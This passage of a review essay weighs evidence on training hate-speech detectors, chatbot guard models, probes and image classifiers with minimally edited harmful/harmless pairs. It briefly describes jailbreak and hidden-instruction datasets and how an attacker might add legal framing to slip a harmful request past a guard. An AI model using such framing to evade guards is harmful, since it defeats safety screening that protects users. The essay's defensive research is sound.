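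Some of the lowest scores came from edits in the other direction, from harmless to hateful. ChatGPT sometimes replied that it could not produce hate speech when asked for these edits. The filter caught only refusals containing the phrase "As a language model", so other polite refusals entered the training data with the label "hate", and one of them scored −4.38.

A correct but difficult example can also score low, so two of the researchers read 100 edits from each automatic editor for each task, without seeing the originals. Overall, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had the wrong label. For ChatGPT alone, the figures were 14% and 42%. This implies that roughly 80% of the edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 had the wrong label, which explains why they made such poor training data.

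These rates also help explain why ChatGPT came closer to the human edits on sexism than on hate speech. If the sample is representative, about a fifth of the labels were wrong in the hate speech training set with ChatGPT edits, but only 3% to 4% were wrong in the sexism set.

The size of the edit mattered too. Polyjuice changed fewer than two words on average, and many of its edits were too slight to remove the sexism or hate. ChatGPT changed 12 to 15 words, while people changed two to seven. ChatGPT's edits were more likely to flip the label, but they also introduced more off-target changes. The five hateful edits with the highest PVI scores all came from ChatGPT and all contain the word "filthy". A detector can learn this edit trace instead of hatefulness. One of the five calls the coronavirus a "filthy disease", which is not hate speech under the usual definition.

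### False alarms on posts that mention women or minorities

A higher overall score doesn't show whether the kinds of errors a detector makes may have changed. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, looked at posts that contain gendered words, such as "woman", or the names of other social groups. Many such posts are harmless, and some are reports by people who have faced abuse. The researchers took these posts from the new-source test sets of the 2021 study and added HateCheck, using only its cases about women for the sexism detectors.

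The table shows how BERT's results changed when edits replaced part of the training data.

| Test | Macro-F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
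| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |

Macro-F1 rose in every row. However, the sexism detector's false positive rate (the share of harmless posts it flagged) more than doubled on posts with gendered words. With logistic regression, both macro-F1 and the false positive rate rose in all four tests.

About half of the posts in this sexism test are sexist, which makes a detector that flags many posts look better than it would where sexism is rarer. If only 50 of 1,000 posts with gendered words were sexist, the detector trained without edits would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 152 harmless posts, at the rates in the first row. The detector trained with edits would catch about 34 and wrongly flag about 350. A platform using the second detector would catch about 16 more sexist posts but wrongly flag about 200 more harmless ones, many of them by or about women.

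Some of this change could come from the detectors simply flagging more text, which a lower threshold would also have produced. Sen and colleagues report only one operating point for each detector, so it is unclear how much of the change is a real improvement. The hate speech result on HateCheck is clearer because both error rates fell, which cannot happen from moving a threshold alone.

### Why deleting a word can teach the wrong lesson

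The quickest way to make many sexist messages harmless is to remove the reference to women. In an example from the 2021 study, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". The original is harmful because it claims that women should be kept out of a job, but the edit changes only who should be kept out. A detector trained on enough such pairs learns to treat the word "females" itself as sexist.

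Sen and colleagues compared the human edits with lists of words and found that 79% of the sexism edits added or removed a gendered word. The word weights that Samory's team published for their logistic regression model show the effect. After the model was trained with edits, "women" became one of its five strongest signs of sexism, with a weight of 3.19. The weight of "girl" rose from 2.94 to 3.28 and that of "man" from 2.05 to 2.80. The strongest sign of a non-sexist message was "people".

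Samory and colleagues count these weights as progress, and in one respect they are. The model trained without edits relied on "Kat", the name of a television host attacked in many rude but non-sexist tweets. The model trained with edits relied instead on words that do relate to sexism, such as "women". But "women" only indicates a message's topic, not whether it is sexist. Replacing ordinary non-sexist messages with edited ones probably made this problem worse, because some of the ordinary messages would have mentioned women harmlessly.

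The hate speech edits were more varied. Only 23% of them changed a word from the list of identity terms and slurs, while 55% changed a word that expresses approval or disapproval. Sen and colleagues think this may be why the hate speech detector did so well on HateCheck. Training on the edits corrected errors on friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Vidgen's annotators had written similar texts, including "It's wonderful having gay people round here", which gave the detector examples of identity terms in harmless sentences. On the real tweets, however, the false positive rate rose from 0.36 to 0.43.

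### Does a mix of edit types help?

As a remedy, Sen and colleagues propose combining edits that directly change the sexist or hateful content, usually by changing a gendered or identity word, with edits that use general devices such as negation. They trained detectors on direct edits only, on general edits only, and on an equal mix of the two. Because some types of edit were scarce, edits made up 20% of the training data in this experiment.

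On HateCheck, BERT detectors trained on direct edits had the highest false positive rates for both tasks. For hate speech, training on the mix reduced false positives without lowering macro-F1. The ranking was less clear on the real tweets.

The paper also reports results for posts from the original source that contain identity terms. For hate speech, BERT's false positive rate was 8% with direct edits, 2% with the mix and zero with general edits alone. That test had only 40 harmless posts, so the gap between direct and mixed edits is about two posts. The sexism test had 385 harmless posts, and its false positive rates were 29% with direct edits, 25% with the mix and 27% with general edits, compared with 21% for training without any edits.

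On this evidence, the mix reduces the problem somewhat but doesn't remove it. The share of edits may matter as much as their type. In the main experiment, where the sexism training set contained more edits, the false positive rate on the same posts was 41%.

Changing the identity in a sentence while keeping its label addresses the detector's reliance on identity words more directly. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) includes prompts for rewriting a sentence to change the identity but keep the meaning. In one example, "she" and "her" become "they" and "their" in a question about a fraud. If both versions have the same label in training, the detector is less likely to learn to rely on the identity word. By contrast, when an editor deletes "women" and changes the label, the word and the label change together.

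### Newer language models

GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and a current model would probably fail less often at the same task. But *iFlip* (2026) reports that methods which ask a language model for an edit in a single pass still often fail to change the label. *iFlip* instead has the model revise the edit repeatedly, using feedback that includes the classifier's confidence and the words that most influenced its decision. Training classifiers on the revised edits improved their accuracy and robustness. However, *iFlip* counts an edit as successful when it changes a model's prediction, which is a weak test for safety data. A detector that treats "women" as a sign of sexism will change its prediction when the word is removed, even if the insult remains.

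*Labels or Input?* (2025) edits hateful memes, which combine a picture with a caption, into neutral versions. People rated the quality of 200 pairs of originals and edits highly, though some errors remained. This is encouraging for edits that make content safe, but edits that make it harmful still face the obstacle that produced ChatGPT's mislabelled refusals. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which generates new toxic texts for training, notes that language models' safety training may keep them from writing truly toxic examples even with tailored prompts.

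Human edits of hateful text beat automatic ones in 2023, but these papers don't show whether they still do. The finding about false alarms is less likely to depend on the editor. The crowd workers whose edits produced it were following their instructions well, since deleting the word "women" is often the smallest change that makes a message non-sexist. ChatGPT also often removed gendered words when it edited sexist messages, and a more capable model given the same instruction could do the same.

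## Do edited pairs improve models that screen requests to chatbots?

The evidence for edited pairs is less direct for models that screen requests to chatbots than for hate speech detectors. The hate speech studies trained the same detector with and without edited copies, but the main experiments on screening models don't include that comparison. Researchers have documented a fault that pairs should correct, and a guard model trained on many pairs scores well, but its developers have not measured how much the pairs contribute to that score.

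### Probes that react to phrasing

Wang and colleagues tested probes on harmless rewrites of malicious prompts, and the probes flagged most of the rewrites. They had told GPT-4o to make the rewrites by replacing each dangerous term with a harmless one that sounded or looked similar, such as "book" for "bomb". Each phrase had to keep its word count, and each sentence its grammar and length.

In one setting, a probe on Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google, learned to distinguish the malicious instructions in the AdvBench dataset from the everyday instructions in the Dolly dataset. It classified all the original test prompts correctly, but only 27.5% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts. All the rewrites were labeled harmless, so the probe flagged the other 72.5% by mistake.

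Some of those flags may have been justified. Wang and colleagues report no check that the rewrites were harmless or made sense, and their instructions to GPT-4o give "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". But the probes accepted most of the rewrites once GPT-4o had paraphrased them, so faulty rewrites are unlikely to explain most of the flags.

Wang and colleagues identify two cues behind these errors. Instruction patterns are stock phrases and sentence structures that recur in a collection's requests, such as "Provide instructions on how to". Trigger words are alarming terms such as "kill". Both cues cause false alarms, and relying on instruction patterns can also let through attacks with unfamiliar phrasing. Probes trained on other malicious collections recognised at most 43% of AdvBench, a failure similar to the one on HarmBench.

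Probes that used logistic regression or a small neural network also fell to between 23% and 30% on rewritten prompts. Probes on the first or middle layer of the language model did as badly on new collections as probes on the last layer.

Wang and colleagues argue that the language models themselves understand harm, since three of them correctly labelled at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four collections when asked directly. But these were the original collections, which even a word-counting classifier can separate well. They did not test the models on the rewrites, which would have been harder.

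The rewrites were also used only to test probes, not to train them. A natural next step would be to add the rewrites to the training data as safe examples.

### HaloGuard's harmless mirrors

The guard model described in *HaloGuard 1.0*, which Astroware AI released in July 2026, applies this idea on a large scale. Its developers first divided a written safety policy, which they call a constitution, into 2,940 subcategories. The entry on choosing accelerants for arson, for example, lists words that also occur in legitimate requests, such as "pour pattern" and "ignition point". It also lists the harmless topics that a guard is most likely to confuse with arson, including analyzing fire investigation reports.

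Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and, where possible, the vocabulary, but changes the purpose. The new purpose is one of nine, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic ones. The developers also tie each counterpart to four to six real laws, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents, so that the safe prompts resemble questions people might ask. The source pool contains 155,769 harmless prompts made this way.

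These mirrors change more than the purpose of the request. Few people who want to burn down a building mention a statute or a government agency, so a guard could learn that such references make a request safe, and an attacker could add one to get a harmful request past it. The developers partly address this by giving both members of a pair the same disguises, such as role-play, claims of authority and educational pretexts. Each disguise then appears under both labels, so it should not affect the verdict. But the guard may still use the mirrors' scholarly framing as a cue.

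The final dataset has about 1.26 million prompts. Harmful prompts make up 35%, harmless prompts near the policy boundary 48%, and ordinary harmless prompts 17%. The developers keep each prompt, its twin and all their translations in the same part of the data, so no test prompt has a twin in the training set.

### What HaloGuard's results show

The table compares HaloGuard's F1 score on each benchmark with the best score among the other open guard models. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

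| Benchmark | HaloGuard, 0.8 billion parameters | HaloGuard, 4 billion parameters | Best other guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 81.0 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 75.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.9 |

The smaller model averages 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best other guard, which has 7 billion parameters. All these figures come from *HaloGuard 1.0*, so the developers measured their own product.

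HaloGuard's lead is largest on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. The developers consider this consistent with their focus on boundary cases, but they also modeled the style of their synthetic prompts on prompts from the training portions of ToxicChat, WildGuard and both Aegis datasets, which probably helped on the matching benchmarks. Of the three benchmarks the developers don't list as style sources, HaloGuard leads on one, ties on another and is slightly behind on HarmBench.

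No ablation isolates the effect of the pairs by training the same model on the same amount of data without the harmless twins and comparing the scores. HaloGuard differs from its competitors in base model, training data, policy and disguises as well as in its pairs, so its lead can't be credited to any one of these differences.

The error rates are also less certain than they appear. For the larger model, one table gives a false positive rate of 4.7% and a false negative rate of 7.7%, while another gives 3.5% and 9.6%. The developers reviewed 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors against their own policy and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong for 77% of the apparent false negatives but only 3% of the apparent false positives. By their account, nearly all of the false positives are real errors, which the pairs are meant to prevent.

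### False alarms in other languages

The closest thing to an ablation is an early version of HaloGuard, for which the developers had translated only the harmful prompts. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

*HaloGuard 1.0* then translated harmful prompts together with their harmless twins. This reduced the false alarms, although the paper does not report by how much. The translated twins also added harmless text in languages that previously had only harmful examples, so translating ordinary safe prompts might have worked just as well.

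Many false alarms remain. In the developers' breakdown by language, the smaller model flags 22.1% of safe prompts in English, 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute the two higher rates to limited training data, and say these language groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples. Their own data contradict the claim about shares, since harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but 25.4% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the false positive rate is 22.5%.

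The Indic data also have the largest share of harmless prompts near the policy boundary, at 55.4%. Poor translations may explain some of the false alarms, but including many such prompts was evidently not enough to prevent them.

### How to write pairs without giveaway words

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, control the wording of their pairs more strictly. They wanted to measure how probes improve with more training data, but found many public safety datasets too easy for this. On some, probes scored almost perfectly after only 32 labelled examples. A classifier that only counts words could often find the right labels too, much as in the study by Wang and colleagues.

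Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote both requests in each of the dataset's 522,671 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. It usually started from a harmful request in a public collection and reworded it as a real person might type it. It then wrote a harmless twin that kept as many of the words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is for a home printer that can produce "passable twenty pound notes", and the twin replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". Because Claude wrote both versions, its habitual phrasing appears under both labels. This removes one source of the edit traces that can arise when a person writes the attack and a model writes the edit.

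A program kept a running count of words that appeared on only one side of a pair. For each word, it calculated

imbalance = pairs with the word only on the harmful side − pairs with the word only on the harmless side

Every minute, the program listed the words whose imbalance had reached 30 in either direction, and later pairs had to use those words on the side where they had appeared less often. For example, a word that appeared only on the harmful side in 50 pairs and only on the harmless side in 15 would have an imbalance of 35, so later pairs would have to use it on the harmless side. In the linear model of editing, this lowers the covariance between individual words and the label.

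The count did not keep every word in balance. By the end, the imbalance was 13,896 towards the harmful side for "never" and 14,815 towards the harmless side for "own". Adding "own" is an easy way to make a request legitimate, as in a twin about supermarket self-checkouts that asks about bagging "bags of your own". A further round of editing cut the imbalances to 7,377 and 5,988, only 1.4% and 1.1% of all pairs, but a probe can combine many weak cues.

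Wu and Wei also rejected any pair whose harmful request contained a word such as "fake", "hack", "illegal" or "steal". This forces the probe to recognise harm without the usual trigger words. But they still allowed those words in the harmless twins, so a probe trained only on these pairs could learn that "hack" is a sign of a safe request. They banned evasion phrases such as "without getting caught" only from the twins, so those phrases could remain a sign of harm.

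The median pair differs by seven words, and 15% of pairs differ by three or fewer. Some edits change the subject as well as removing the harmful content. In one pair, the harmful request is for a chant mocking liberal men, and the edited request is for a question about the liberal record on housing.

A label check on each request separately flagged 5.26% of the pairs, or about 27,500. Most of these had a harmful request that seemed too mild or unclear, and few had an edit that failed to flip the label. Wu and Wei kept all of them in the dataset. Failed flips seem much rarer here than among ChatGPT's edits of sexist and hateful text in the 2023 study, though the two studies used different checks.

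Wu and Wei then reused the requests to build two more datasets. One puts both requests in a pair inside the same jailbreak, a text designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The other hides them inside the same document, email or tool output. Because the surrounding text is identical, the label depends only on the request. A harmless request inside a jailbreak is therefore labeled safe, which would not suit an operator who wants to flag every jailbreak attempt.

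### How many pairs does a probe need?

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 language models using between 32 and one million labelled examples, with each pair providing two. They measured error as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing has an error of 0.5 and a perfect probe 0.

Their most detailed results are for a dataset of true and false statements, in which the edit replaces a correct fact with a wrong one. For the Qwen2.5 family of models, the error approximately follows

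error = *F* + (0.5 − *F*) · 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*·√*N*)

*D* is the number of labelled examples, *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *F* is the lowest error a model of that size can reach, roughly 0.15·*N*^(−0.22). The table shows the formula's results for three model sizes.

| Labelled examples | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
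| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The measured errors differ from the formula's predictions by about 0.03 on average. For the 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the data from 500 to 5,000 pairs cuts the error by more than half, but increasing it from 50,000 to 500,000 barely changes it. Probes on larger models learn faster and end up more accurate.

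The same formula, with different constants, fits the datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks and hidden instructions, though sometimes less closely. The number of pairs after which models stop improving therefore varies by task.

The best type of probe depends on the amount of data too. On the 32-billion-parameter model, a simple probe that reads only the last token did better with fewer than about 9,100 examples, while a larger probe that reads every token and layer was more accurate with more. These results are again for true and false statements.

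Each probe was tested on 36,000 new examples built the same way as its training data. The curves therefore show how quickly probes learn to separate such pairs, but not whether this makes them better at screening real requests. The curves also do not compare training on pairs with training on the same number of unrelated examples. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how many harmful requests a probe catches at a false positive rate of 1%.

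### Training on the user's intent instead

Another remedy is to keep the prompts unchanged and give the model more information about each one. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people describe in one sentence what each user was trying to achieve, then label the prompt as safe or harmful. The researchers trained classifiers to produce both the intent and the label.

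Their dataset has only 1,275 prompts. To find difficult ones, they trained a preliminary classifier on part of WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and selected prompts from the rest that the classifier rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. On these prompts, the new human labels matched the original ones only 72% of the time.

Training on the intents and labels raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, from 0.749 to 0.792 across five benchmarks. Reinforcement learning gave the best result, 0.836. The classifier wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training favoured those with higher rewards. Answers with the wrong label received no reward. For the rest, the reward depended on how well the stated intent matched the human description, as judged by another language model.

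Unlike the HaloGuard developers, Ferrao and colleagues tested how much their main idea contributed. They trained a second classifier that also had to state the user's intent, but rewarded it only for the correct format and label.

| Benchmark | Reward for the label only | Reward for the label and intent |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| XSTest | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
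| ToxicChat | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.818 | 0.836 |

The largest gains were on XSTest and ToxicChat. XSTest contains the safe questions with alarming words that misled Wang's probes, so rewarding the intent seems to reduce reliance on trigger words. Scores fell slightly on WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0.

The full reward also penalised intents of unusual length, so the accuracy of the intent may not explain the whole difference. The judge was also imperfect. It agreed with an expert on whether to reject a stated intent 74% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 80% of the time.

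Another method used the intents in preference pairs, with the human description as the preferred output and a wrong interpretation from the model as the rejected one. The best version reached an average F1 of 0.812. But across ten sets of rejected outputs, the two variants averaged 0.795 and 0.786, about the same as ordinary training on the intents.

In several false alarms on ToxicChat, the classifier correctly described a harmless intent but still labeled the prompt harmful, apparently because of its keywords. Edited pairs might help, since they show the same keywords with both labels. They require more training data but add no computation when the guard is in use. A classifier that states the intent must generate extra text for every request, which a probe cannot do. The best such classifier took about 25 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 5 for the version trained directly on intents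 and labels.

### Which comparison would decide between them?

The published scores don't show which remedy works better. HaloGuard's smaller model scores higher than the best intent-trained classifier on all four benchmarks they share, with 83.5 against 74.3 on ToxicChat, for example. But HaloGuard was trained on more than a million prompts, compared with 1,275 for the other classifier, and some of HaloGuard's prompts were modelled on training data for the same benchmarks. The test conditions also seem to differ, since WildGuard, an older guard model, scores 70.8 on ToxicChat in one paper and 65.2 in the other.

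A fair comparison would be to train the same model on four datasets with equal numbers of prompts: ordinary labelled prompts, the same kind of prompts with some replaced by edited twins, ordinary prompts with stated intents, and prompts with both twins and intents. Since a human description of intent costs more than a machine-written twin, a second comparison could use datasets that cost the same to make.

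The tests would need real requests from sources that contributed nothing to the training data, with each guard's threshold set to a false positive rate of 1%. They should also include harmless rewrites by people or by a different language model. If training on twins improved results only on twins from the same editor, the guard would probably have learned that editor's habits. If the guard also caught more attacks among the real requests, that would be good evidence for using pairs. The classifier trained on both twins and intents would show whether each method corrects errors that the other leaves.

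## Do edited pairs improve classifiers of unsafe images?

Edited images seem to help classifiers a little when developers add them to ordinary safe pictures, but make classifiers much worse when they replace those pictures. There is less evidence than for hate speech. Four projects from 2025 and 2026 trained classifiers on edited images, and only one compared the edited images with the same number of unedited ones.

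### How SafetyPairs edits a picture

Helbling and colleagues, at Apple and Georgia Tech, start from LlavaGuard, a collection of images that pairs each unsafe image with a safety policy and a written reason why the image breaks it. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) is given the policy and captions the image. GPT-4o then turns the caption and the written reason into an edit instruction of fewer than 15 words, such as "Replace the lit cigarette with a pencil." In the prompt, the researchers ask for the smallest change that makes the image acceptable and forbid changes to its perspective or composition.

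An image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, carries out the instruction four times with different random seeds. GPT-4o also writes roughly five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. It then answers them for each edited picture, and a single wrong answer disqualifies the picture. In one case, this check caught a needless change to a flag. If all four edits fail, the process starts again with a new instruction, for up to three rounds.

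The questions check only whether the edit was made, not whether the picture is now safe, because vision-language models are poor judges of safety. A picture can therefore pass with the wrong label. The edit that swaps an attacker's knife for a baseball bat would pass, because its questions cover only whether he is holding a knife and whether he is holding a bat. Members of the team then looked over the pictures that passed, but the paper describes this check too as a comparison with the edit instruction, so a badly chosen edit could pass both checks.

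Only about 22 of every 100 attempts survived, because the questions eliminated 72% of the edited pictures and the human check rejected 23% of the rest. The process took about three days on four graphics processors and produced 1,510 pairs. Failed attempts use little computing time, but they probably affect which hazards the dataset includes. A cigarette is easy to replace, but a scene that is violent throughout may fail in every round and be left out.

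Helbling and colleagues edit only towards safety, mainly for the sake of realism, which also means that they create no new harmful images.

### The pairs as a test

In their first experiment, Helbling and colleagues gave eight vision-language models a picture and the policy and asked for a verdict. They compared the models' results on the pairs with their results on a sample of 4,329 LlavaGuard images, about half of them safe. The table shows the change from LlavaGuard to the pairs, in percent. The last column can be calculated from the other two because about half of the images in each set are safe.

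| Model | Accuracy | Unsafe images caught | Safe images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 72.9 → 69.9 | 67.4 → 61.7 | 78.4 → 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 66.9 → 63.2 | 44.5 → 37.0 | 89.3 → 89.4 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 67.9 → 64.3 | 46.8 → 37.1 | 89.0 → 91.5 |
| InternVL3, 14 billion | 62.5 → 57.9 | 31.6 → 20.9 | 93.4 → 94.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 75.3 → 73.0 | 69.9 → 64.2 | 80.7 → 81.8 |
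| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 70.9 → 67.0 | 55.3 → 47.0 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 7 billion | 67.3 → 67.1 | 51.2 → 43.6 | 83.4 → 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 → 63.1 | 46.2 → 39.2 | 90.0 → 87.0 |

Every model was less accurate on the pairs, though the difference was very small for LLaVA. By far the most common error was calling both pictures in a pair safe. Helbling and colleagues suggest that the models struggle because they represent the two pictures so similarly. They found that LLaVA's image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector of numbers, gave the two pictures in a pair more similar vectors than it gave LlavaGuard images and their closest matches in the opposite class. LLaVA also made more errors on pairs with more similar vectors.

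However, the last two columns of the table show that almost all of the drop in accuracy came from the unsafe pictures, which nobody had edited. The models accepted the edited pictures about as often as natural safe ones, and slightly more often on average. The most likely reason is that the process keeps unsafe pictures with small, removable hazards, which models tend to overlook. If so, the same unsafe pictures would have lowered the scores about as much without their edited partners. GPT-4o is the exception, since it also flagged noticeably more of the edited pictures than of the natural safe ones.

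These scores are low for models that were given the full policy, but all eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### The pairs as training data

In the second experiment, Helbling and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each safety category on the vectors from four kinds of image encoder. The baseline training sets had between 2 and 32 images per class. The researchers then added edited, safe versions of the unsafe images and tested the probes on LlavaGuard images left out of training. The probes trained with edited images had higher F1 and AUROC scores. The paper shows these gains only as curves, without numbers.

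In Joshi and He's linear model, edited pairs weaken shortcuts, which is a reason to expect some improvement. Weakening shortcuts matters most when examples are scarce. With two unsafe pictures and two safe ones, any accidental difference can separate the classes, for example if only the unsafe pictures were taken outdoors.

The edit also gives the probe information from LlavaGuard's written explanations of what is wrong with each picture. An encoder such as DINOv2 works on images alone and cannot use the text, but the edited picture shows which part of the image the text refers to. However, if the encoder gives the original and edited pictures nearly the same vector, the difference between them is mostly noise and the probe learns little from the pair.

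The probes trained with edited images also had more training data. Adding one edited image for each unsafe one turns a set of 64 images into 96. The paper describes no control with the same number of extra natural safe images, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from editing. The training sets were also very small. In Joshi and He's tests on sentence pairs, edited examples lost their advantage at about 2,000 training examples, and LlavaGuard alone has more images than that.

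### Replacing safe pictures with edited ones

*Automatic Synthesis of Safe Counterfactuals for Harmful Images* (Lee, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, includes the comparison that SafetyPairs lacks. In Lee's method, one model captions the picture, a language model identifies the harmful content and rewrites the caption without it, and a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion redraws the whole picture from the original image and the new caption. Lee doesn't filter out failed edits.

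Lee first trained classifiers on 1,000 unsafe images from UnsafeBench, a public collection of safe and unsafe images, and 1,000 safe ones. When the safe images also came from UnsafeBench, the classifiers labeled 80.3% of test images correctly. When the safe images were redrawn versions of the unsafe ones, accuracy fell to about 43%. On self-harm, it fell from 84.9% to between 21.6% and 24.1%, depending on the editing prompts. Most errors were safe images labeled unsafe.

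Lee attributes the failure partly to the lack of natural safe pictures in the training data. The classifier was trained only on unsafe pictures and their redrawn versions, and the natural safe pictures in UnsafeBench look very different from the unsafe ones. Another likely cause is an edit trace. Every safe training image came from the same diffusion model, so the classifier could have learned to treat any picture without that model's texture as unsafe. Zangooei and colleagues found a similar result for text, where pairs alone made much worse training data than pairs combined with ordinary examples.

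Lee then kept the UnsafeBench training images and added 10% more, either from UnsafeBench or from the redrawn set. The redrawn images here come from prompts with examples tailored to each category. The table shows F1 scores from 0 to 100.

| Category | Nothing added | 10% more unedited images | 10% redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 79.1 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| Self-harm | 56.3 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
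| Hate | 59.3 | 55.3 | 63.7 |
| Deception | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.6 |
| Public and personal health | 81.4 | 83.0 | 88.0 |

Training on redrawn images worked better than training on the same number of unedited ones in four of the five categories. This is the best evidence from the four projects that edited images help beyond simply adding more data. But the thesis reports these results for only five of its ten categories, and describes those five as ones that improved. With the simplest prompts, redrawn images beat unedited ones in only two of the five, self-harm (by just 0.2 points) and hate.

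The differences are also small in absolute terms. The reported percentages imply about 155 to 200 test images per category. In the health category, accuracy was 88.4% with extra unedited images and 91.6% with redrawn ones, a difference of about five correctly classified images.

An out-of-domain test on UnsafeDiffusion, a collection of AI-generated pictures, gave weaker results. Accuracy rose from 50.9% to 52.0%, 53.6% and 54.3% as Lee added redrawn images amounting to 30%, 60% and 90% of the original training set. This test had no control with extra unedited images, and even the best score is barely above guessing. Lee points out that the two collections also differ in what counts as unsafe. For example, UnsafeBench has a health category, which includes syringes and cigarettes, that UnsafeDiffusion lacks.

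Many of the redrawn pictures were not clearly safe. Four volunteers rated 50 unsafe originals and three redrawn versions of each on a scale from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The originals averaged −0.44 and the standard redrawn version averaged 0.28. The volunteers ranked the original as the safest of the four pictures 11% of the time. Lee's classifiers were trained on all of these failures as "safe" examples, though the SafetyPairs filters would probably have removed some of them.

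Lee also tried inpainting, which repaints only the objects that the language model considers harmful. Volunteers found the inpainted pictures at least somewhat similar to the original 42% of the time, compared with 65% for the standard version, even though inpainting should preserve more of the picture. Lee suspects that repeated passes through the diffusion model, one for each object, degraded the image.

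### Do the edits stop classifiers from reacting to women?

A bias in existing filters partly motivated the thesis. Lee cites research by Leu and colleagues which found that filters for sexual content are more likely to flag pictures with feminine features. Most sexual images collected from the internet show women, so a classifier can learn to treat a woman's presence as harmful even when she is doing something ordinary. The sexism detectors that gave a high weight to the word "women" had a similar fault.

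Edited pairs could correct this if the edit keeps the woman and changes what makes the picture sexual. But an edit that removes her would strengthen the association, just as replacing "females" with "AI" did in the text data. Lee leaves this choice to the language model. One example in the prompts is a car advertisement with a woman in revealing clothing draped across the hood, next to men in business clothes. A model could make this picture acceptable by changing her clothes and pose, or by deleting her.

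The thesis doesn't report how often its classifiers flag harmless pictures of women, with or without edited training data. Sexual images are also not among the five categories for which it reports improvements. Instead, Lee measures how tightly the misclassified images cluster on a two-dimensional map of their vectors, on the theory that a biased classifier keeps misjudging the same kinds of picture. Adding redrawn images raised the score only slightly, from 0.317 to 0.337, where higher means less clustering. This measure is indirect, and a more direct test would count false alarms on harmless pictures of women and men in similar settings.

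### One pair under five policies

Whether a picture is safe depends on the policy, but so far each picture has had one label. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, present SafeEditBench, a test set of about 60 pairs made from LlavaGuard images. They edited the images with Google's Nano Banana, which might turn a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every picture under five policies. All of the pictures are safe under the most permissive policy, while 59% are unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even kissing.

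A developer who changes the policy has to recheck the labels of existing pairs. Under the most permissive policy, both pictures in every pair are safe, while under the strictest, the edited picture may still be unsafe because of something the editor left in, such as a bare shoulder.

Piao and colleagues had planned to edit images both towards and away from safety, but Nano Banana refuses to produce explicitly harmful images, so they could only edit towards safety. Editors can refuse those edits too. When Lee tried OpenAI's GPT-image-1 in place of Stable Diffusion, it refused some pictures because the originals were too explicit. If commercial editors refuse the most explicit pictures, the edited pairs will cover those hazards poorly. Under Joshi and He's linear model, classifiers trained on such pairs would give those hazards too little weight.

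Piao and colleagues used the same method to make training data from the unsafe images in LlavaGuard's training set. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts under the stated policy. The table compares training on the edited pairs with training on the original LlavaGuard data. Scores are F1, except under the most permissive policy, where every image is safe and the score is accuracy.

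| Training data | Most permissive policy | Second | Third | Fourth | Strictest policy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| Original LlavaGuard data | 44.1 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 64.7 | 45.6 |
| Edited pairs | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 49.4 |

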